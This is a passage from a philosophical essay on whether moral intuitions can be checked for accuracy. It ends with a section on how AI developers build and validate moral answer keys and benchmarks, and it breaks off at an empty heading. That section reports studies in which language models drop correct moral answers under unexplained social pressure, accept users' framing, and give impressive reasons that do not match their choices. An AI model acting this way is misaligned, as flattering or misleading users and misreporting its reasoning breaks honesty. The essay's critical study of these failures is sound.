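The lack of a track record doesn't fully explain the oddity either. Davia and Palmira imagine Dave, who believes that torturing babies is wrong only because Dana says so. Nobody doubts that Dana is right about this, but we would still wonder why Dave had to ask. So even if moral experts had records as good as a weather forecaster's, we might be reluctant to take their word.

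Cholbi (2018), in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, distinguishes having moral knowledge from giving other people good reason to trust it. A moral expert who had only the knowledge would be of little use to anyone looking for advice. Cholbi thinks that non-experts can still do some checking. They can reject an adviser who contradicts herself, can't explain why she treats similar cases differently, or has no answer to simple objections. He concedes that supporters of rival theories may pass these tests equally well, so the tests can expose a bad adviser but may not show which of two plausible advisers is right.

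He also argues that a moral expert has to know the correct moral theory. People consult experts when their own intuitions conflict or when they have none, and they need reasons as well as a verdict. If so, someone choosing between a utilitarian adviser and a Kantian one would have to find out which theory is correct before she could tell which was the expert. This brings back Cummins's dilemma, because by then she would no longer need either adviser's moral intuitions.

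## Views on which moral truth depends on our responses

Anyone who wants to calibrate moral intuitions assumes that they can be wrong, just as we check a thermometer because its reading can differ from the actual temperature. But if our own responses make acts right or wrong, we may have much less room to be mistaken about which acts are right.

It would be odd to demand an independent check on whether people who laugh at a joke have detected real funniness. In *Truth in Ethics*, Wright (1995) says it makes no sense to suppose that something is funny in a way humans could never recognize. He adds that many people would find it hardly more sensible to suppose that an act is wrong in a way that a receptive and careful moral thinker could never discover.

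The simplest version of this idea is a formula:

An act is wrong if and only if suitable people, in suitable conditions, would disapprove of it.

Philosophers call these views *response-dependent*, a term that Mark Johnston introduced in 1989. A moral realist could accept the formula too, so the two views differ over which side of it explains the other. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* traces this question to Plato's *Euthyphro*, where Socrates and Euthyphro agree that the gods love all pious acts and no others. Socrates thinks the gods love these acts because they are pious, while Euthyphro thinks the acts are pious because the gods love them. Similarly, a realist can say that suitable people would disapprove of the transplant because it is wrong, whereas on a response-dependent view it is wrong because they would disapprove.

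### Color, and what is left to check

Color is the usual model for these views. A rose is red, on this account, if and only if it would look red to people with normal eyesight in good light. People can still make mistakes about color. Cowie and Rowland point out, in their introduction to a collection on companions in guilt, that roses aren't blue just because someone thinks they are. If I doubt my judgment of a shirt in a shop with yellow lighting, I can take it outside, and I don't also need to find out whether daylight reveals its real color.

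Suppose wrongness works the same way, and suitable people are those who understand the facts, are calm and have nothing to gain. To check Anna's verdict on Transplant, we would ask whether she noticed that the young man had refused, whether the story frightened her, and whether she was waiting for a kidney herself. We could answer these questions without any opinion about whether the surgeon may operate.

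On these views, a moral claim is true if we would accept it under certain conditions. These conditions are close to the ones Rawls placed on considered judgments, which didn't seem to test for accuracy. But if such a view is true, a judgment that meets its conditions is correct, because there is no further fact it has to match. So if someone is 80% sure that she met every condition, and thinks she would be right half the time if she hadn't, she should be 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90% confident in her verdict.

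This would be the independent check that the critics thought impossible. But it depends on accepting the formula, and on describing the suitable people and conditions without using moral intuitions.

### The versions of Lewis, Johnston and Wright

David Lewis's version is about value in general. In *Dispositional theories of value*, Lewis (1999) says that values are exactly the things we would tend to value under ideal conditions. To value something, for Lewis, is to want to want it. Conditions are ideal when we imagine the thing as fully and vividly as we can, and "we" means the speaker and people with similar dispositions. He thinks we can be wrong about what is valuable, since we may not have imagined it well enough.

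Lewis called his theory of value "subjectivism with bells and whistles" (quoted in Nolan 2021, *What Would Lewis Do?*). We can't directly infer from it what the surgeon may do. Michael Smith notes in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston 1989) that a theory of rightness would have to be derived from Lewis's theory of value together with other things. We can't assume that the right act is the one that produces the most value, because Lewis rejected consequentialism as a guide to everyday ethics.

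Johnston gave a more general definition, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes from a 1998 paper. A property is response-dependent if we can know, just by reflecting, that a thing must have it if and only if the thing is disposed to produce a certain response in all actual and possible subjects under certain conditions. Johnston also saw a difficulty. We want to say that a rose looks red *because* it is red, but this no longer seems to explain anything if being red is just being disposed to look red. The same difficulty seems to arise if we want to say that people were outraged by an operation because it was wrong.

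Pettit (2005), in *Response-Dependence Theories*, describes a way around this. "Red" could refer to an ordinary physical property, such as the way a surface reflects light, and our responses would explain only why the word refers to that property. Speakers who want to pick out the same property learn to discount whatever makes them disagree, such as yellow lighting. Favorable conditions are those without such influences.

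If "wrong" works like this, we could describe the favorable conditions without using moral terms. But the slave-owning philosophers imagined earlier found that people gave less consistent answers after meeting a runaway slave. This method would lead them to discount judgments influenced by sympathy, as we discount color judgments made under yellow light.

Wright's version starts from a puzzle about chameleons. A red chameleon is sitting on a green carpet in the dark. If we turn on a light to see its color, it will turn green. We can't say that it is red if and only if it would look red in good light, because it is red now and wouldn't. Moral cases can have the same problem. It may be harmless to read a friend's letter aloud in an empty room, but not with a suitable judge there to hear it. Wright therefore makes the formula apply only when the conditions actually hold:

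If the conditions hold, then x is red if and only if the subject judges that x is red.

He then sets four tests for whether the subject's judgments determine the facts:

1. Anyone who has the concept can know by reflection that the formula is true.
2. The conditions don't just amount to "whatever it takes to judge correctly".
3. The conditions don't assume any facts about which things have the property.
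4. There is no better explanation of why the formula passes the other three tests.

The fourth test excludes pain. People can't be wrong about whether they are in pain, but that is because they are directly aware of it, not because judging that they are in pain puts them in pain.

Wright thinks color passes all four tests and shape doesn't. We can measure the sides and angles of a square, and we know only from experience that the measurements will agree with how it looks. So we can correct a visual judgment of shape by measuring, which is the kind of check critics want for moral intuition.

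Wright's moral example is the judgment that Jones's remark was culpably insensitive. A suitable judge has to examine Jones's motives and the consequences he could have foreseen, make no mistakes of fact or logic, and take everything morally relevant into account. But the judge must also be "morally suitable", which Wright explains as accepting the right moral principles or having the right intuitions. This requirement fails the third test, because we need to know some moral facts to say who is suitable. It also seems to fail the second, since someone with all the right principles and intuitions could hardly judge wrongly. Wright concluded in 1988 that the comparison between morality and color is misconceived.

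Wright later proposed a looser connection. Roughly, a claim is *superassertible* if we could have grounds for it that would survive any amount of further scrutiny and information. He thinks superassertibility can serve as truth in subjects where no truth is beyond our reach, and ethics may be one of them. We would then have to find out whether the grounds for Anna's verdict would survive. New facts about transplants might obviously improve her information, but utilitarians and their critics would disagree about whether giving up her feeling of horror was an improvement.

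### Who counts as a suitable judge

If we describe the suitable judge in moral terms, we need moral intuitions to recognize one. Suppose the judge has to be fair. A utilitarian may think that a fair person gives the five patients' lives five times the weight of the young man's, while a critic thinks that a fair person wouldn't weigh his life against theirs at all. The best reply is that the formula isn't meant to explain morality to someone with no moral views. We also explain "red" in terms of "looks red", and may still learn something about how colors depend on us. This reasonably defends the formula as an account of what wrongness is, but we couldn't use the formula to calibrate anyone's intuitions.

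We could avoid moral terms by defining a suitable judge as whoever gets moral questions right. McGonigal (2005), in *Moral Facts and Suitably Informed Subjects*, points out that the formula is then trivially true. It would be like saying a thermometer is accurate whenever it reads correctly.

The remaining option is a neutral description with some content. McGonigal discusses one by Alison Denham, whose ideal judge has no relevant false beliefs or gaps in knowledge, and can imagine other people's concerns as they feel from the inside. Denham concedes that nobody is ever in this position. McGonigal thinks that we therefore couldn't acquire moral concepts. A blind person can learn to keep track of colors with the help of people who see them, but couldn't do it if nobody could see and they had to work out what sighted people would say.

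Denham could answer that some people do reach the ideal position, though nobody can tell who they are. McGonigal replies that a person would then have no reason to prefer her own verdict to the verdict of someone who seemed equally well placed. If Anna and Carl disagree about Transplant, the formula implies that a suitable judge's verdict is right, but neither can find out whether they are such a judge.

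More ordinary conditions, like daylight for colors, would make it easier to tell who qualifies, but calm and well-informed people with nothing at stake probably already disagree about Transplant. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, calls nonconvergence a recurring problem for theories like Lewis's. If the formula requires all suitable people to disapprove, one dissenter makes the operation permissible. If it requires only most of them, we need a reason to think that the majority's response determines whether the operation is wrong. We could also say that the operation is wrong relative to Anna and permissible relative to Carl, but each thought the other was mistaken.

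Another question is why these conditions count and others don't. *Analytical Dispositionalism and Practical Reason* raises the question of whether our own responses, in favorable circumstances, settle this too. If they don't, there seems to be at least one fact about what matters that doesn't depend on us, the kind of fact the theory was meant to avoid. Mutch, in a doctoral thesis defending a view of this kind, replies that the choice isn't arbitrary because the aim is to capture how people use moral words. If we ignore what frightened or misinformed people say about right and wrong, the theory should too. This seems right but incomplete, since the people of Gilead may use moral words in a way that favors obedient judges.

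### Constructing moral truths

Constructivists compare moral thinking to making a decision rather than to seeing a color. They hold that moral truths are what follows from the standpoint of someone who values things or has to choose. On this view, Anna could be mistaken about what follows from that standpoint, but there would be no further moral facts for her to miss.

Sharon Street, who offered her evolutionary argument as an objection to realism, defends a version of this view that starts from the values a person already has. On her view, you have a reason to do something if that follows from your values together with the facts. Suppose Anna cares most about not using people, and Ben cares most about how many survive. If each has a consistent set of values, it may be true for Anna that the surgeon should refuse and true for Ben that the surgeon should operate.

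This changes the charge of circularity. A realist who compares Anna's intuitions with one another learns only whether they fit together. But for Street, the values behind those intuitions are part of what makes a verdict correct, so comparing them is the right way to find errors. Brandt's complaint about coherent fictions no longer applies, because Anna's values aren't supposed to describe anything. Her verdict could still be mistaken, so we would have to check whether she has the facts right and whether the verdict fits with everything else she values.

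Christine Korsgaard thinks that the same conclusions follow for everyone. Her argument in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) runs roughly as follows:

1. Human beings can step back from a desire and ask whether it gives them a reason to act.
2. They find reasons in how they think of themselves, for instance as a doctor or a mother.
3. They need these identities only because they are creatures who need reasons, so to value any identity they must value their own humanity.
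4. Reasons are things people can share, so anyone who values her own humanity must also value other people's.

If this works, we could learn that people matter without relying on any moral intuition, and could use the result to test some of our intuitions. That result would still be hard to apply to Transplant. The surgeon who operates seems not to value the young man's humanity, but a utilitarian will say the same about the surgeon who lets five people die.

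The last step is the most doubtful, because it seems possible to value one's own ability to choose without caring about anyone else's. Korsgaard replies that reasons, like the meanings of words, cannot be private, and that when someone calls out to you, you already treat the call as a reason to stop. But a person could understand other people's reasons and still deny that they are reasons for him. Street thinks nothing so specific follows from valuing as such.

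### The coherent cruel person

Allan Gibbard imagined a perfectly consistent version of the emperor Caligula, who wants above all to make other people suffer. This Caligula knows all the facts, reasons perfectly, and can vividly imagine his victims' pain, which he enjoys. On Street's view, he has good reason to torture people. He also seems to meet any neutral description of a suitable judge, but he wouldn't disapprove of torture.

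Street accepts this conclusion but replies that we find it shocking partly because we imagine an ordinary cruel man, who almost certainly has other values that his cruelty violates. Someone with no such values would be stranger than anyone we have ever met, and the rest of us would still have good reason to lock him up. Korsgaard would say that Caligula isn't consistent, which brings us back to her last step.

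Lewis can exclude Caligula by saying that he isn't one of "us". But then what is valuable seems to depend on who we happen to be. Lewis says his theory doesn't quite imply that different things would have been values if we had been differently disposed, but he admits that it "comes too close for comfort". One repair is to define wrongness by the dispositions we *actually* have. Torture would then be wrong even in a world where everyone had come to enjoy it. But philosophers in Gilead could define "wrong" by *their* actual dispositions, and Lewis thought that this repair mainly makes the worry harder to express.

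Svavarsdóttir (2020), in *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value*, quotes a bolder defence from Lewis. He says that when we investigate values, we ignore the possibility that they differ from what we are disposed to value, because there is no such possibility. He asks anyone who disagrees to explain in detail how they could differ. Svavarsdóttir first describes someone who cares about having very clean and tidy surroundings but doubts that this has much value. She also thinks a theological story would supply the detail, perhaps one in which God decides what has value. She concludes that Lewis hasn't shown that his theory captures our ordinary concept of value, though we might have reasons to adopt it as a new one.

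The example of Caligula relies on the intuition that it would be wrong for him to torture people. Realists who trust moral intuition can use that intuition as evidence, but calibration critics can't, since they have told everyone else to set such intuitions aside.

Realists think these theories give up too much to close the gap. They want to say that everyone could be wrong about an act even after thinking about it as well as people can, and that Caligula is making a mistake, rather than only that he is dangerous and unlike us. Street can answer that this requires moral facts that realists can't show anyone has ever detected.

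### Intuitions about one's own concepts

Another way to narrow the gap is to change what intuitions are about. In *Philosophical theory and intuitional evidence* (Goldman 2002), Goldman and Joel Pust argue that a kind of mental state is a basic source of evidence only if such states reliably indicate that their contents are true. They think the best way to explain how intuitions could do this is to take them as evidence about the thinker's own concepts, understood as structures in her mind. When the transplant seems wrong to Anna, this is evidence that her concept of wrongness applies to it.

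Anna's concept presumably helps to cause her intuition, which would explain how the source works. Psychologists could also test the intuition without deciding what the surgeon should do. They could ask Anna about a hundred similar cases, work out which features her concept responds to, and see whether her verdict on Transplant fits the pattern. If her verdict changed with the order of the cases, that would be evidence that it was a poor guide to her concept, or that her concept has no settled boundary there.

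But Anna wanted to know what the surgeon should do. Earlenbaugh and Molyneux (2009), in *If Intuitions Must Be Evidential then Philosophy is in Big Trouble*, object that many philosophers, including many moral realists, are trying to learn about things that don't depend on our minds. Similarly, people who believe in God don't think God's existence depends on how we apply the concept. Goldman and Pust's proposal also makes it hard to see what Anna and Carl disagree about, since both of their intuitions could be accurate if they have different concepts of wrongness.

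Jackman (2005), in *Intuitions and Semantic Theory*, explains how some theories of meaning would connect our concept of justice to justice itself. If the descriptions we associate with the word "justice" determine what it refers to, we learn about justice by examining those descriptions. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued in the 1970s that many words don't work this way. In Putnam's example, people on another planet have the same thoughts as we do about a liquid that looks and tastes like water, but their word "water" refers to something else because the liquid has a different chemical structure.

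Jackman doubts that we can tell a similar story about morality. It is hard to imagine two worlds in which everyone has the same thoughts and feelings, but act utilitarianism is true in only one of them. He suggests this is because norms are standards that we in some sense set. But a realist who thinks that basic moral truths couldn't have been different will also deny that two such worlds are possible. She will say that act utilitarianism is true in every possible world or in none, and that everyone could be wrong about it.

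Jackman also mentions the name "Madagascar", which originally applied to part of the African mainland. Marco Polo mistakenly used it for the island, and his usage caught on. Most philosophers would now say that the name refers to the island, so the mistaken usage became correct. If moral words worked like this, people who persisted in calling slavery permissible could eventually make "slavery is permissible" true in their sense of the word. A realist would say that they had only changed what "permissible" means.

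### Intuitions as attitudes

*Expressivists* think that moral claims express attitudes instead of describing facts. Wright names A. J. Ayer, R. M. Hare, Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard as defenders. If Anna's intuition about the surgeon is a feeling of disapproval, it is neither reliable nor unreliable, just as a cheer at a football match is neither accurate nor inaccurate. Someone could say this about only some intuitions. For example, horror at the operation may be an attitude, while the intuition that "better than" is transitive is a belief.

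If the intuition is an attitude, the demand to calibrate it looks misplaced. But this also seems to weaken the case against act utilitarianism, because that case used the intuition as evidence that the theory is false. A philosopher who cites an attitude is objecting to the theory, but it is less clear that he has given a reason to think it false.

Wright's main objection to expressivism concerns moral reasoning. It is irrational to accept that stealing is wrong, and that if stealing is wrong then helping others to steal is wrong, but deny that helping others to steal is wrong. On one of Blackburn's proposals, the second premise expresses approval of disapproving of the helper if one disapproves of the thief. Wright objects that, on this proposal, someone who accepts both premises but doesn't disapprove of the helper has only failed to live up to her own values. Blackburn's other proposals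 treat the failure as a real clash between attitudes. Wright doubts that expressivists have solved the problem, and adds that people argue about morality by standards too demanding for a mere exchange of feelings.

Blackburn also tries to explain how an expressivist can admit to being wrong. When Anna says she might be mistaken about the surgeon, she is allowing that her attitude might change if she became better informed, more consistent or more sympathetic. She can check whether her disapproval depends on a false belief about the case. She can also ask whether she approves of where it came from, such as a rule about doctors she learned as a child. But she has to rely on her other attitudes to decide which changes would be improvements, and a realist will object that Carl can do the same with his own.

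## Validating the moral judgments used to train and test AI

Whether a verdict on Transplant states a fact or expresses an attitude, a company that builds a chatbot has to decide how the chatbot should answer questions about such cases. A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that learns to continue text by training on a huge amount of human writing, and the model picks up moral opinions from that writing. Developers then train it further to prefer some answers to others. This requires an *answer key*, a set of labels they count as correct when they train or score the model's moral judgments.

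A developer can measure very precisely how often a model agrees with the moral judgments in the answer key, but will find it much harder to establish how often those judgments are right.

### Where the labels come from

Developers can ask people to label acts as right or wrong, or to choose the better of two replies. They often train a second program, called a reward model, to predict these choices, and then use its predictions to train the chatbot. Developers can also write principles and have a model grade answers by them, or let a model rate answers, including its own, without anyone checking each rating.

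Written principles still depend on somebody's moral judgment. *Governing AI through character*, a study of the public texts of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argues that the company's judgments enter early, when it chooses principles, labels and thresholds. People disagree about what counts as harmless or respectful, and developers must turn that disagreement into a principle, a score or a ranked list before they can train on it. The study calls this *moral compression*. Moral compression also affects which objections count later. Claude may disagree openly or refuse a harmful request, but other disagreement counts as misalignment.

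Using a model as the rater raises a different problem, because we would have to know that it notices what matters morally before we could trust it to judge whether another model does. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026) compares this to having students mark each other's homework.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) describes how researchers turned human opinions into an answer key for two older datasets. One of them, ETHICS, dates from 2021 and contains more than 130,000 scenarios. In one scenario, the narrator has fed a neighbor's dog expired meat, and the model has to say whether this was clearly wrong. The short scenarios came from English-speaking workers in the United States, Canada and Britain, hired through a website for small paid tasks. Several workers labelled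 each item, and the researchers kept only items on which enough of them agreed, for instance four out of five. Longer cases came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly.

This filter removes careless labels and unclear questions, but it also hides disagreement. Suppose the researchers had shown Transplant to five people drawn at random from a population like the one in Gleichgerrcht and Young's survey, where 82.9% refused to operate. About 80% of the time, at least four of the five would refuse, and the case would enter the dataset labeled "wrong". About 0.4% of the time, at least four would favor operating. The rest of the time, the researchers would discard the case. The training data would not show that about one person in six disagrees.

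The Commonsense Norm Bank is larger, with about 1.7 million judgments on questions such as whether it is polite to quit a job with no notice. Many of these judgments come from existing datasets, including ETHICS, so a model that does well on both hasn't passed two independent tests. Norm Bank's creators presented it as a record of what the participants thought, not as a standard of what is right.

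It is also getting harder to know whether labels collected from people were written by them. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues cite a study in which up to 45% of the responses to a survey were produced with the help of language models. A developer who tests a model against such labels may be comparing it with other models, much as Roxanne compared her fuel gauge with beliefs she had taken from the gauge.

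### What a high score establishes

In mathematics, a developer can ask a model for a formal proof and let a proof checker score it. Mathematicians who disagree about an axiom can still accept the score.

Moral questions seldom allow an independent check. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) came close in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, using a logic solver, a program that tests whether several conditions can hold together, on 185 dilemmas that a model had extracted from four nineteenth-century novels. For 156 of them, the solver confirmed that a character could fulfil either of two duties but not both. It couldn't determine which duty mattered more, because that information wasn't in its input, and someone would have had to resolve the dilemma first to supply it.

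So a high score on a moral benchmark, a standard test for comparing models, shows that the model agrees with the labellers. Suppose a model matches the answer key on 95% of yes-or-no questions. If the key is right 80% of the time, the model is right 75% to 85% of the time, but if the key is right only 30% of the time, the model is right 25% to 35% of the time. A model that was always right would score 80% against the more accurate key, lower than a model that had copied the labellers' mistakes.

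Models also agree with people more on some questions than on others. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared models' judgments of real dilemmas with people's. The models came close to people's judgments where most people agreed. Where people were divided, the models did not reproduce the range of opinion, and they relied on a narrower set of values than people did.

A model may also reach the right verdict for a bad reason. Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, point out that a test of verdicts alone can't distinguish valid reasoning from an accidental pattern in the training data. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, similarly criticize tests that mainly check whether a model matches human judgments.

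In 2026, Julia Haas and colleagues published a roadmap for better tests in *Nature*. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) explains that they distinguish *moral performance*, giving acceptable answers, from *moral competence*, giving them for appropriate reasons. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes the obstacles they describe. A model may reproduce patterns from its training data that only look like reasoning, which they call the *facsimile problem*. A moral question usually involves many considerations at once, mixed with irrelevant details. The same model can also answer from several incompatible moral outlooks.

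The distinction matters most when a model is given cases that nobody has labelled. UAB, the university of one of the roadmap's authors, gives the example of a model that allocates organs for transplant. If we knew that it ranked patients for good reasons, we could be more confident about how it would rank the next patient. But a test of reasons also needs an answer key, so somebody has to decide which reasons are good.

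### Labels from a model's own coherence

Alizadeh and colleagues tried to get moral labels without asking anyone for them. They began with *base models*, which have learned to continue text but haven't had the further training that makes a chatbot. They then used a method called Internal Coherence Maximization, which works roughly like this:

1. Label a few claims true or false at random.
2. Propose a label for another claim, or change an earlier one.
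3. Remove contradictions, such as saying both that A is better than B and that B is better than A.
4. Keep the change if it makes the labels easier for the model to predict from one another. Occasionally keep a change that doesn't, so that the search doesn't get stuck.
5. Repeat.

Labels from each of four models matched the human labels at least 81% of the time on a sample of 2,024 items from Norm Bank. The model Mistral 7B went from 67% to 96% agreement on the everyday scenarios in ETHICS, but only from 49% to 60% on the utilitarian items, which ask which of two experiences is more pleasant. Models trained on labels produced this way did about as well as models trained on human labels.

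This could save developers a lot of money. But all of these percentages measure agreement with human labels, so the method still depends on those labels for scoring, even though it doesn't use them in training. The most likely explanation for the agreement is that the models were trained on an enormous amount of human moral opinion. A base model trained on the books of Gilead would presumably rate Gilead's labels as the most coherent, and it would do badly on ETHICS and well on a benchmark written in Gilead. Like the three churchgoers who remembered their church's teaching, a model can accurately report what people believe without showing whether those beliefs are right.

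Alizadeh and colleagues accept that the method seems to work only for concepts already prominent in the model. They also cite the objection that irrelevant patterns can pass the test used by earlier methods that looked only for consistency.

### Steadier answers without better judgment

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, hoped that training a model to argue better would also improve its judgments. They gave a small model, Gemma-4 4B, the dilemmas from the novels and had it write eight arguments about each from an assigned point of view, such as utilitarianism or care ethics. The same model then compared all 28 pairs in both orders. If its choice changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. Training made the model more likely to produce the kind of argument that won.

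The researchers had first checked the judge on arguments that people had written and rated. When it preferred the same argument in both orders, it chose the one that people rated higher 78.5% of the time. They then tested the trained model on other benchmarks:

| How often the model… | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| changes its verdict when the two options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
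| sides with the narrator, whichever party tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| picks the moral that the key assigns to a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The first row shows a real improvement, since the order of the options can't make an act right or wrong. But the training did little or nothing to improve the other results. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts will reach them from whatever premises the user has supplied. Consistent with this, the trained model used "must" and "should" much more often.

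The fable test is the weakest evidence here. The model got slightly worse at matching fables with their accepted morals, but that task is closer to reading comprehension than to ethics. The second row is more useful because it needs no answer key. If Anna and Carl have quarreled, and the model tells each of them that the other is at fault, at least one of those answers is probably wrong. The researchers count this as a test of validity, but it also tests consistency. So their results show that one kind of consistency can improve while another doesn't, which is a good reason not to treat steadiness under reordering as a sign of sound judgment.

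The risk of relying on a single check was even clearer when the researchers put four well-chosen examples in front of each question, without any training. The original model then changed its verdict with the order only 2.1% of the time and also took the narrator's side less often, in 26.8% of cases, but it accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of posts. A developer who checked only for order effects would have chosen this version, which was the easiest for users to mislead.

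Researchers can also add irrelevant material to a case and check whether a model still identifies the same morally relevant features. In *Discerning What Matters* (2025), Kilov, Hendy and colleagues scored models against a baseline from ethicists. In the 2026 study, Kilov and several of the same researchers looked for a method that didn't need such a baseline for every case. They had models write 1,000 short moral cases and then added noise, such as an unrelated emotional story, extra details or an old chat. Eight models listed the morally relevant features of each case with and without the noise.

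The researchers compared the lists by turning them into *embeddings*, strings of numbers that are more alike when texts have similar meanings. Identical texts score 1. The models averaged between 0.80 and 0.86, while lists about unrelated cases averaged between 0.57 and 0.69. A much weaker model sometimes scored as low as lists about unrelated cases, so it was at least possible to fail the test.

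Kilov and colleagues conclude that the models mostly identified the same features despite the noise. This is encouraging, but the test was easy to pass, because two lists about the same story will usually resemble each other more than lists about different stories, even if one omits the most important fact. The noise also changed how many features most of the models listed, and the researchers concede that their measure may be too coarse to show whether anything morally important changed. They also note that a model could score perfectly by giving the same vague list every time.

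The test still relies on some judgments about what matters morally, though these are easier than a verdict on Transplant. The researchers assumed, based on earlier comparisons with people, that the models do well on the original cases, and two experts looked at 30 of the altered ones to confirm that the added details were irrelevant.

### Pressure from users

Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, tested whether models can tell good corrections from bad ones. Nine models answered a question, then answered it again after reading a message that said, without giving a reason, that experts or most people favored one of the answers. The researchers recorded how often a model corrected a wrong answer when the message favored the one in the answer key, and how often it gave up a right answer when the message favored a different one. They then divided the first rate by the second.

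On factual questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o corrected 20.9% of its wrong answers and abandoned 6.4% of its right ones, a ratio of about 3.3. On moral questions from ETHICS, the rates were 15.3% and 13.1%, a ratio of 1.17. Across all nine models, the average ratio was 1.58 on factual questions and 1.04 on moral questions. Asking the models to reason step by step raised both moral rates from about 37% to about 51%. Telling them to judge independently of what others think lowered them to 16% and 17%.

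Kim and Flanigan conclude that the models follow moral pressure regardless of its direction. But before any pressure, the models agreed with the moral key only 50.3% of the time, which is about chance. If a model's answers are unrelated to the key, messages pointing towards the key should sway it about as much as messages pointing away, so we should expect a ratio near 1.

That starting score is strange. Llama 3.1 70B, one of the nine models, agreed with the key 49.4% of the time, yet Alizadeh and colleagues got labels from its base version that matched ETHICS 94% of the time on questions about justice and duty. So the way Kim and Flanigan posed the questions may have hidden much of what the models had learned. Their study does show that these models, now old, often changed a moral answer because someone mentioned experts or a majority, which we can recognize as a weakness in an adviser without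 using a key.

### Moral language, choices and conduct

A model can also give impressive reasons that have little to do with what it chooses. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models six moral dilemmas, such as the trolley problem. Another model sorted the answers into the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development, which run from fear of punishment to universal principles. The top two stages accounted for 86% of the answers, compared with about 20% for human adults.

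Most models' reasons broadly agreed with their choices. The overall association was 0.61, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). But a few models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, tended to give high-stage reasons for choices that the researchers assigned to lower stages. Kasat and colleagues suspect that training rewards the vocabulary of mature moral thought, whether or not the model reasons that way. They call this "moral ventriloquism".

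The evidence for a mismatch is weaker than the name suggests. Kohlberg graded people's reasons and not their choices, since two people at the same stage can reach opposite verdicts, so it isn't clear what makes a choice low-stage. A more direct test would be to change the fact given as the reason in a model's answer. If the answer is that a man must return some money because he promised to, we can remove the promise from the story and see whether the verdict changes. If it doesn't, the promise probably had little effect on the verdict, and we can learn this without knowing what the man should do.

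Questionnaires are an even less direct guide to conduct. Psychologists accept a questionnaire partly because people's scores on it predict what they do. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, checked whether the same is true of language models. They gave 17 models standard questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, then practical tasks such as writing reference letters, recommending neighborhoods and advising people on dilemmas.

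Models with higher questionnaire scores for sexism tended to have higher scores for racism, as people do, with a correlation of 0.47, which made the scores look meaningful. But models with lower scores for sexism and racism tended to behave worse on the tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low score for sexism but wrote letters that dwelt on how warm female candidates were. For purity, the part of morality concerned with contamination and degradation, the scores had at most a weak positive correlation with the models' advice.

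Researchers had validated these questionnaires for people, but that validation didn't carry over to AI models. This failure also shows why a developer can't learn how a model will act just by asking about its values.

### Bad reasoning or a bad test

A low score may reflect a flaw in the test rather than in the model. *MoReBench* (Handoko, Siegel and Lee, 2026) tries to grade how a model reasons about a moral dilemma, not only the outcome it reaches. Philosophers wrote 10 to 30 criteria for each case, and a judge model decides whether an answer meets each one. Even the best models scored only about 75%.

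Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, attribute much of this to the criteria. They first asked models to write their own criteria, as the philosophers had done. Lists from three leading models covered 84% to 89% of what the philosophers had listed. The same models' essays had covered only about 70%, perhaps because a good essay follows one line of argument and doesn't mention everything.

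MoReBench's instructions call for criteria that most good answers would meet, but some of the philosophers' criteria combined several demands or added conditions such as "suitable and humane". GPT-5.4 then went through all 11,450 criteria and proposed more general wording where it judged that the instructions required it, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the proposals. Together they changed 44% of the criteria, which raised the average score of 13 models from 70.9 to 89.3.

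This shows that the low scores were partly due to how the philosophers had phrased the test, but it is less convincing as evidence that the models reason well. Models did the rewriting and the judging, and a more general criterion is usually easier to meet. After the changes, the small Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0 and the much larger Claude Sonnet 4 scored 84.2, so the new test may no longer separate good reasoning from adequate reasoning. Nobody gave the test to people, so we don't know what a philosopher's essay would have scored.

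Zhu and Lazar can fairly say they judged the benchmark by its own rules. But whether "humane" is an unnecessary extra in a criterion or its whole point is a moral question, and the two sides could still disagree about it after seeing all the data.

### What developers can check

Developers can check a lot without settling such questions. They can measure whether a model contradicts itself and whether its verdict changes with the order of the options. They can also change one detail of a case at a time to see whether the model responds to the facts. That check requires some view about which details matter, but often a modest one. Hardly anyone thinks a patient's favorite color should affect her place in the queue for a kidney. People do disagree about whether her age should, so a developer who tests whether a model ignores age has taken a side.

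*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* proposes measuring structural conditions of this sort before anyone chooses the values a model should have. That order seems sensible, because a model that contradicts itself can't follow any standard reliably. But a consistent model could still follow a terrible standard, as with Gilead.

Developers can also test how faithfully a model follows a standard they have written down. One benchmark that Alizadeh and colleagues use combines 38 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people, which gives 8,094 claims, such as that women have the right to equal pay. Chatbots failed to affirm the right in about 10% of cases, and the labels from the coherence method in 4.1%. These figures measure how closely the models keep to the declaration. Even a perfect score would give someone who doubts the declaration's position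 on property, for example, no reason to accept it.

Ambiguous wording can distort even a test of fidelity. The claim that women *have* the right to equal pay could be about the law, and a model could reasonably call it false in a country where the law doesn't grant that right. The models made fewer errors when the claims used "should have", which suggests that the original wording had mixed up the legal question with the moral one.

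Developers can ask the people whom a model affects whether they accept how it decides. A hospital could show patients, donors and staff how a model ranks candidates for a kidney and count how many approve. A survey can measure acceptance fairly well if people understand what they are approving. Approval from users alone is a poorer guide, because someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel may just like being told she is right.

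### Whether legitimacy is enough

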